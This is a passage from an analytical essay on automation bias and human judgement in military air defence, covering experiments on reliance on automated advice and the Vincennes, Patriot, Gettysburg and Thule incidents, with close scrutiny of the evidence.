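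These results assume that the person and the machine observe uncorrelated properties of the object, such as its appearance and its radio emissions. An officer who sees only the symbol has no separate source of information, so the calculated shares are too high for that officer. The model also assumes that the person knows the machine's abilities. It ignores time, so it gives the same share to an officer who must approve each engagement and to one who can only stop it. Those shares would probably differ with a missile 90 seconds away, because a slow response would prevent the shot if approval were required but allow it if the officer could only veto.

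Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" does not ensure that the human has a meaningful role, and this follows from their calculations. They also expect that future weapons will almost certainly be better than people at telling fighters from civilians. Their model gives no support for this prediction, because it takes the abilities of both people and weapons as given.

### Students, rectangles and a coloured square

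Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students, playing quality inspectors, judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective. The lengths of good and defective products overlapped, and the experimenters varied this overlap to make the task easier or harder. A small square turned red or green to show the verdict of one of two automated classifiers. The accurate classifier flagged 87 percent of defects and 13 percent of good items, and the less accurate one flagged 69 and 31 percent. Each student made 100 decisions with each classifier, and the first 50 were for learning.

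| Student | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except where a less accurate student worked with an accurate classifier. These students should almost always have followed the classifier, but they based nearly half of the decision on their own judgment, so they did worse than the classifier would have alone. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability.

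The students' ratings of their own contribution followed the same pattern as the measured shares. If that holds for military operators, asking them could be an easy way to find out which systems leave them little to do. But the students learned after every trial whether they had been right, while an officer who lets a track pass may never find out what it was.

The experiment differs from an operations room in other ways too. Most of the students came from the engineering faculty. They had up to 30 seconds for each item, and four in ten items had a defect. They could also see the rectangle itself and judge it for themselves. If they had seen only the coloured square, they would have had no better option than to follow it.

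### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

The largest study of military advice from AI, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

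In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which the survey described as extensively tested or still in testing. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was correct.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice varied with their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those with some, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small, and the estimate for people with the most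 background is uncertain because few people knew much about AI. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about it correctly.

Other differences were also modest. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and describing a human analyst the same way raised it by 1.6. People who had got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score. People followed the human slightly more often when the survey described the adviser as well tested, but they preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

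These figures don't measure automation bias in the strict sense, because Horowitz and Kahn counted any change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a change could be a mistake or a sensible correction. A person who is guessing also loses nothing by following advice, and participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

In the same data, people seem to have often resisted the advice. Since the recommendation was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted about half of the first answers. Even if every switch followed a contradiction, people switched in only about 46 percent of those cases and otherwise kept their first answer, which was often little more than a guess.

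### West Point cadets and the public

Military training might change these results. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

This time the researchers counted mistakes separately, using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the public in 9 percent. Both figures include rounds in which the advice was right, so they understate how often participants followed wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts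 for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15 to 21.3, don't overlap.

The gap is large, but the study doesn't establish that training caused it. Cadets scored 77 percent in practice and the public 52 percent, and people who can do a task need less advice. Adjusting for scores in five practice rounds probably removes only part of that difference. The public sample also came from nine countries and answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay doesn't matter because the task did not change. That seems optimistic, since trust in AI may have changed over those years.

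The paper also describes the cadets as better calibrated, since they switched their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds after advice from a well-tested source and 4.6 percent after advice from one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two sources. Paying attention to testing is a good habit for a future officer, but it couldn't have made the cadets' answers more accurate in this experiment because the well-tested source was right no more often than the one still in testing.

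Cadets and the public showed similar levels of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. Both groups accepted wrong advice far less often.

That comparison may exaggerate the aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe the rounds as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they count 1,592 of them for the public. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, would give about 1,560 rounds with advice, whether or not it agreed with the first answer. The 516 rounds for cadets match the same calculation. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. Participants who were already right and kept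 their answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. This could also hide a difference between the groups, because cadets were more likely to be right at first.

The experiment could detect only one kind of automation bias, following wrong advice. It had no equivalent of a track that the software never reports, so it did not test whether people assume nothing is there when the software reports nothing. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but Yeh and Wickens had seen a closely related effect in military personnel 25 years earlier, in a much smaller sample.

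### Too much trust or too little

Automation bias is not a general rule. The less accurate students at Tel Aviv relied too little on a good classifier. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants an X-ray screening task with simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what participants believed was another person. Participants relied too little on both. In these tasks, people may therefore be favouring their own judgement more than rejecting machines.

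But the cueing experiments do show over-reliance, and Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review with a similar finding, that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A system's first serious mistake might therefore be more dangerous for a crew whose system has been right for months than for a crew that sees small mistakes every day.

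Timing may explain much of the difference. In the aircraft surveys, people committed to an answer before they received advice, and many then defended it. A cue directs people's eyes before they have formed a view. An officer looking at a radar symbol is more like someone given a cue, and often has no separate view to defend. The surveys therefore probably understate how readily such an officer would follow a wrong label. This is a guess, because none of these studies directly compared guidance given before and after people formed a view.

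If order matters, a crew could keep a person's judgement independent by asking for it first. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tried something similar with a simulated Mars landing. In two studies, each with 90 online participants, people decided whether a probe should land, saw a computer's recommendation, and then made a final choice. The computer was always right in one study and right 60 percent of the time in the other. Some groups first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. These groups made better judgements before and after the recommendation, and better recognised when the computer was wrong.

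The comparison groups never saw that information, so the benefit may have come from knowing more rather than from seeing it earlier. Participants also had no time limit. An officer with 50 tracks can't judge each one before looking at its symbol, but a ship's crew could do this for the few tracks they are considering firing at. A second officer could look at the camera picture without knowing the software's result. Using the figures at the start of this section, if that officer and the software both identified a threat, the chance of a real one would be 43 percent. If the officer had already seen the software's flag, their agreement might raise the chance very little above the original 16 percent.

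## Sound data misread: USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. Several people in the ship's combat information centre had agreed that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, but many of them had probably got the idea from one another. The ship's computers had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civil transponder code.

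Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the cruiser's combined radar, computer and weapon system, in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The tapes don't show what the captain and his two senior officers had selected on their displays. The internal voice circuits that carried most of the crew's reports aren't on Fogarty's list of recorded circuits, so accounts of what people said on them rely largely on memory.

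### A gunfight and an expected fighter

The cruiser USS Vincennes was already fighting when the airliner took off. At 0615 Greenwich time, Iranian gunboats fired near its helicopter. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed on two groups of boats and opened fire at 0643, and the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. At 0650 one of its guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off desks in the combat information centre.

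The crew also had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, and intelligence had warned of an attack around 4 July. Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle with the US Navy in April. An Iranian patrol aircraft west of the cruiser was well placed to guide an attack.

On a normal day, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14, though the gunfight made a fighter more likely than usual. Fogarty's list of scheduled airline flights for that day contains six departures from Bandar Abbas, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day from there over the previous eight days. The timetable aboard the Vincennes listed Flight 655 for 0620, and the flight left 27 minutes late. The identification supervisor, whose job was to identify each track, looked at the timetable when the track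 appeared but didn't connect it to Flight 655.

### Seven minutes

The second column of this table relies on the Bandar Abbas control tower, the pilot's last position report and the recollections of people aboard USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles east of the Vincennes. Distances are in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

| Time | What the airliner did | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
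|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | Took off with code 6760 and clearance to climb to 14,000 feet | 900 feet at 47 miles; code 6760 | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0648–0649 | Climbed along its airway | 2,500 feet at 44 miles; track number changed from 4474 to 4131 | Sent the first radio warning |
| 0650 | Climbed; Sides saw 5,000 feet | 6,160 feet at 34 miles; still only code 6760 | Reported a military code and a "possible F-14" |
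| 0651 | Climbed; Sides read 7,000 feet | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Told the regional commander that an F-14 was closing; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
| 0652 | Climbed; Sides saw 10,000 to 11,000 feet | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, 9,200 feet at 22 miles | Held fire at 20 miles; some operators later remembered a descent |
| 0653 | Climbed; Sides saw 11,000 feet | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,000 feet at 14 miles | Began to tell the captain that it was descending |
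| 0654 | Reported passing 12,000 feet; two missiles hit it | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet at impact | Turned the firing key at 0654:05 |

Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had known of a possible threat for less than four of those minutes and was directing the gunfight at the same time. He had permission to fire at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings, but waited, partly because the ship had picked up no signals from a fighter's radar. The aircraft was covering more than six miles a minute. Rogers wanted to fire before it came much closer than 10 miles, because Iran had missiles that could hit a ship from 13 miles away. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated in an endorsement of the Fogarty report that this left less than a minute for the final decision.

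The airliner never answered the radio warnings. The American ships broadcast five on a military distress frequency, which airliners don't normally monitor, and four on the international distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and two sets of controllers to listen to the international frequency. Most of the warnings gave a course and speed and addressed an "unknown aircraft" or an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard one might not have realised it was meant for him. Only the warning that Sides sent at 0653 seems to have mentioned the transponder code.

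### A military code from the wrong place

The military code probably came from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor queried transponders with a separate control box, which accepted replies only from a set range of distances, called the gate. The supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track's symbol moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed near the runway because an operator had to move it by hand. By 0650 the airliner was about 13 miles closer to the ship than the runway was. The supervisor then read a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

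A reply from the ground at that distance would normally be hard to receive. But that day layers of air over the sea were trapping radio waves and carrying them unusually far, so a parked military aircraft could have replied. Fogarty couldn't identify which one did. An Iranian C-130 transport was transmitting a similar-looking code, 11 in Mode 1, but it took off at about the time of the missile launch, too late to explain the report at 0650.

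One crew member did query the aircraft again. The tactical information coordinator, who passed track reports to the captain's team, received only a Mode 3 reply, the kind an airliner gives, but continued to call the aircraft an F-14. Military aircraft can also use Mode 3, so the reply didn't rule out a fighter, but the second query had failed to confirm the only specific evidence for one.

### How a climb became a descent

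Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began to report a descent, which Crist put at 1,000 feet per mile. The airliner was in fact climbing about 300 feet per mile. Between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, 20 to 30 seconds passed.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or that listeners mistook range for altitude. Either mistake fits the numbers well, because someone who took ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles for thousands of feet would think the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. Nobody can confirm this explanation without a recording of the circuit.

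A change of track number may also have caused some of the confusion. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. Sides had reported the same aircraft as 4131, and when Aegis matched the two tracks, it kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester reported a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away as 4474 over the shared data network. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the strike aircraft.

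Fogarty concluded that no track mix-up occurred on the network, because the network never assigned track number 4131 to two aircraft. But the number that passed from one aircraft to another was 4474. His timeline shows that an operator aboard the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds at 0652 and got data for an aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, while the airliner was at about 9,000 feet and 360 knots. Another operator later remembered the airliner being at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away and then descending. If people heard 11,900 feet and then 9,000 feet and thought both figures were for one aircraft, they would have believed it was descending, although each figure was correct.

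This explanation is a guess. The number 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator called it up, probably before the coordinator began reporting a descent. The reused number therefore explains the earlier memories of a descent, and the speed of 450 knots, better than it explains the final reports. The tapes don't include what Rogers selected on his display, so they can't show whether he looked up 4474.

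Some of the wrong figures described the aircraft after the missiles hit. The ship's written report put it at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots, and several of the crew remembered that altitude. Fogarty found that the airliner passed that altitude 33 seconds after impact, as it fell. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles per hour. The 445 knots in the ship's report is 512 miles per hour, so Crowe's figures probably came from the ship. Crowe also wrongly said that the aircraft was outside its air corridor.

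### What Aegis did and did not assert

The tapes support neither of two opposite claims that appear in later retellings, including some recent writing on AI. One is that Aegis identified the plane as an airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The other is that Aegis misidentified the airliner as a fighter.

Aegis reported the aircraft's position, course, speed, altitude and transponder code essentially correctly, but not its type. In his endorsement of the Fogarty report, Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Its radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Code 6760 and a steady climb were consistent with an airliner, but the crew had to draw that conclusion themselves.

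People also supplied the hostile labels. One operator entered "unknown, assumed enemy" because standing orders required that label for every track from Iran. Another attached the tag "F-14" to the symbol on the large screens after hearing the identification supervisor's report. The ship had an automatic rule for labeling tracks as assumed enemies, but it applied only to aircraft flying at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the airliner's speed.

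The second version would be fairer if "Aegis" meant the crew and all their equipment together. The control box displayed a real military reply but did not indicate that it came from somewhere other than the selected track. Anyone who looked at the large screen afterwards saw "F-14" beside an accurate position and could easily have assumed that the computer had produced both.

### Stress, displays and the captain

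The official explanation was human error under stress. Fogarty brought in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested that the coordinator had unconsciously changed the data to fit an attack he already expected, which they called "scenario fulfilment". This explanation fits the coordinator's behaviour after the second transponder query and reports that he ended up shouting. But the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that stress "may have" played a major role. Stress doesn't explain why the crew got the altitude wrong but gave the correct course and speed in their radio warnings.

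Inexperience contributed too. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him as an adviser, and a less experienced officer was coordinating the ship's air defence. When the console prompted this officer to select a weapon, he pressed the wrong button five times. He pressed the right one three seconds after Rogers had turned the firing key. Fogarty thought the tactical information coordinator saw the less experienced officer as a weak leader and took over, which gave the coordinator's mistaken reports more influence.

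The design of the displays explains some of the mistakes better than stress does. The four large screens in front of the senior officers showed position, course and speed but couldn't show altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to read its altitude on a small text display, remember it and compare it with a later reading. One large screen drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The airliner was about three miles from the centre, well inside the airway, yet Rogers counted that distance as a sign that it wasn't a normal flight.

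The crew could have caught the error on their displays, however. Crist pointed out that Rogers's adviser had a text display directly in front of him and that a quick look would have shown the altitude increasing. The adviser said he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with. The Navy faulted him for not adequately verifying what he passed on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Three other people backed up the coordinator's report, but Crowe couldn't tell whether they had reached that view independently.

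The case against Rogers depends partly on evidence from USS Sides. Its captain, David Carlson, was also tracking the aircraft and correctly judged it no threat. It wasn't going to pass close to his ship, it showed no sign of a fighter's radar, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a regular airline flight. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* recounts that Carlson thought the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. But the Sides was a less capable ship, and he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced equipment, had a better picture, so he didn't share his assessment, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

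Carlson later said the cruiser had been too aggressive. His judgement shows that a competent captain could read the same evidence differently, which weakens Crowe's claim that Rogers had no other prudent course. But Carlson's decision was easier, because the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes and his own ship wasn't in a gunfight. Rogers's earlier decision to pursue the gunboats is more open to criticism than his actions in the final minute, because it put the cruiser under an airway while he was focused on the boats.

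The senior officers disagreed about how much the wrong reports mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft would still have been an "assumed hostile" closing on the ship and not answering. If Crowe was right, better displays alone would not have saved the airliner. The rule that labelled every track from Iran an assumed enemy, and the habit of treating silence as a threat, would have mattered more.

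Fogarty found no culpable conduct by any Navy personnel, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The inquiry wasn't independent. Fogarty worked on Crist's staff, and the regional commander who had approved the shot also served under Crist. Crist censured one officer, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

### Changes to displays and training

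To address the specific errors, Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and to find a way to make the transponder gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending and to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also proposed exercises in which some target drones would fly like airliners close to simulated attackers, so that crews who had to operate among airliners could train for those conditions. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

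Fogarty's proposed radio warning began with the aircraft's transponder code, which a pilot could recognise at once. Crist rejected this wording because he considered the regional command's own revision adequate.

Fogarty also called for research on stress aboard ships with complex combat systems. In 1990 the Navy began the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which put teams of sailors through simulated encounters with ambiguous aircraft. It developed training in which teams practised passing on information without being asked, checking one another's reports and reviewing their mistakes. This training would have been useful to the adviser who repeated an altitude without checking it, and to the captain of another ship who assumed he didn't need to share his doubts.

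The programme's researchers also built an experimental display for commanders. It plotted a track's altitude against its range over time, so that a climbing aircraft appeared as a rising line instead of a changing number. Another panel listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. In simulator trials, officers with this display needed fewer exchanges to clarify the situation and recognised more of the important contacts early. The second panel could have listed code 6760, the climb and the airway as evidence for an airliner, but only if someone had entered an airliner as a possible explanation. It would also have listed the military code as evidence against one.

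## Wrong symbols, believed and disbelieved

The crew that shot down Flight 655 misread accurate data. In other cases the equipment gave false information, and operators had minutes or less to decide whether to believe it. American crews believed it and fired on friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and over the Red Sea in 2024. American and Soviet officers held back after false warnings of nuclear attack in 1960 and 1983.

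### A Tornado that descended like a missile

Shortly before midnight Greenwich time on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it began its descent, the screen of an American Patriot battery showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar transmissions, heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both airmen aboard.

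Patriot's software misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Nothing in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, suggests that the radar got the aircraft's position or speed wrong. The software compared each track's flight profile with criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began to descend. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Tighter criteria could miss a weapon that Iraq had acquired in secret, but the Board was probably right, because coalition aircraft were flying more than a thousand sorties a day.

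The lack of an IFF reply made the label look better supported than it was. The software already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and a valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. A crew that checked the IFF and got no reply therefore learned little that the software hadn't already used.

IFF had problems on both the aircraft and the battery. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the Board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but a crew who didn't know about the fault couldn't use it. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Board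 counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Loading them would have helped only if the Tornado could still respond in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled both modes.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. Waiting would probably have helped, because the Board expected the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army's training taught crews to engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. The crew broke no rule by firing, because the rules of engagement let them shoot at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence and their screen showed the Tornado as one.

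### A missile track with no missile

On 2 April 2003 another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how a precaution adopted after the first shooting contributed to the second. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant.

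Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone switched its launcher back to ready. This was supposed to give people a second look at each track.

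Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The Army later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. They were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or had forgotten, and the first launcher to become ready fired.

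The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker searched the area where the ballistic missile should have been and found the F/A-18. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, instead describes the event as a firing at an aircraft that had been classified as a ballistic missile. That would mean the symbol represented the F/A-18 but misclassified it, whereas in Hawley's account the symbol didn't represent any real object. If Hawley is right, even a perfect IFF reply from the F/A-18 would not have corrected the error. Hawley's account is more detailed and explains why the missile hit an aircraft nobody had aimed at, but it is a personal account from 14 years after the event. The panel warned that the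 data were often insufficient to establish exact causes.

Whether the director "believed" the symbol is also doubtful. The director took it seriously enough to prepare, which seems reasonable for a possible missile attack, and that preparation caused the equipment to fire. An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight.

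### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks automatic operation suited that job, since little else would be flying there and a nuclear war would justify great risks. Patriot works lower, among aircraft. Early studies, some of them Hawley's, found its rules too "brittle" for ambiguous cases, and the Army's first guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

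That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time for people to control each step. Hawley says the Army was complacent afterwards. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about automation in air defence, and after the 2003 shootings an Army investigator told him the paper had predicted everything. Because he wrote the warning before the shootings, it is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, though people rarely reread warnings that came to nothing.

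The crews' trust had some basis. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended in 2003. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did too. But those nine missiles flew among about 41,000 coalition sorties. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have reported as many false missiles as real ones. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. That rate was low, but mistakes still made up two of the 11 engagements that Hawley counts.

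Each flight could pass within view of many of the roughly 60 Patriot units, so the panel estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. With that many observations, even a very rare fault will eventually occur. The panel found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The panel also criticised an operating procedure that was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, and asked for operators to have more control.

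Hawley's experience suggests that remedy is harder than it sounds. The Army general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right, and that an inadequately trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. The Army later taught trainees to question the system's classifications and gave them cases like those of 2003, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

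The opposite remedy is also risky. After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but permission would often have come too late to intercept a ballistic missile. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot would have had to stop.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on military accidents, uses the 2003 shootings as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software contribute to accidents. The Tornado case fits this argument well, because the overly broad criteria were in the software before the crew arrived. The F/A-18 case fits less well, because commanders improvised the standby procedure in the field, and it failed because a person misjudged how it would interact with the automatic mode.

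### An "unknown" contact over the Red Sea

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The ship's displays were wrong mostly because they did not show the jets as friendly.

The ship's IFF sometimes showed stale data or left out Mode 5 replies, according to the Navy's investigation, quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A new watch had taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that these operators didn't know about the fault. They saw unknown contacts. Crew members thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had recently faced Houthi drones and missiles, and the jets were identified as anti-ship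 cruise missiles. Press accounts of the heavily redacted report don't make clear whether software or a person made that identification.

An operator who knows that IFF is broken should treat an "unknown" label as weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile. In the earlier example of 980 friendly and 20 hostile aircraft, about 71 percent of those that did not reply were friendly. If a fault hides every reply, all 1,000 appear not to reply, and 98 percent are friendly. The label is the same in both cases, so somebody has to tell the operator about the fault.

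Several other checks were weak that night. Link 16 had been down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m., roughly two and a half hours before the shooting. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The crew could still use voice radio, but some calls went unacknowledged. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

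The cruiser fired the two missiles within about a minute of each other. The first jet's crew saw one missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew lit their afterburners, and the other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." After that call, the carrier group's battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

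Investigators blamed many people, partly for relying too much on the ship's technology, but they blamed the commanding officer most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the available information. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. Both findings can be true, because the information that would have saved the jet existed aboard the ship and in the carrier group, but much of it never reached the captain. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge what he should have noticed himself.

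### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon and reported it as a Soviet missile attack on the United States.

The moon is about 384,400 kilometres away, so a radar echo from it takes about 2.564 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent many more pulses. Suppose it sends one every 50 milliseconds and its computer matches each echo with the latest pulse. The moon's echo arrives 14 milliseconds after one of those later pulses, so the computer places the object about 2,100 kilometres away. The real radar correctly detected an echo from a real object. Its timing differed from this example, but a similar mismatch probably explains how something so distant could look like missiles.

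The details of what happened next are harder to establish. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, states that NORAD received the warning "with a certainty of 99.9 percent". Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* mentions dozens of missiles and NORAD's highest level of alert, but cites the Union of Concerned Scientists for the alert level. An article hosted by the National Security Archive also cites the Union. Because the three accounts share a source, they do not independently confirm one another.

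Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology, repeats a more dramatic version from a popular book on nuclear war, in which aircraft took off, crews fuelled missiles and officers had their fingers on buttons for 20 minutes. It wrongly calls the radar "White Alice", which was a communications network in Alaska, and puts the moon about 20 percent too far away. The claim that aircraft took off may also be wrong. The National Security Archive gives the shortest and safest version, in which a radar in Greenland picked up "echoes from the moon" and this led to a false warning.

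The 99.9 percent figure, if genuine, may have meant that the signals fitted the computer's pattern for missiles much better than they fitted noise. It can't have been the probability of an attack. A computer with no category for the moon could produce a figure that high and still be wrong, as could an image detector trained without images of harvesters.

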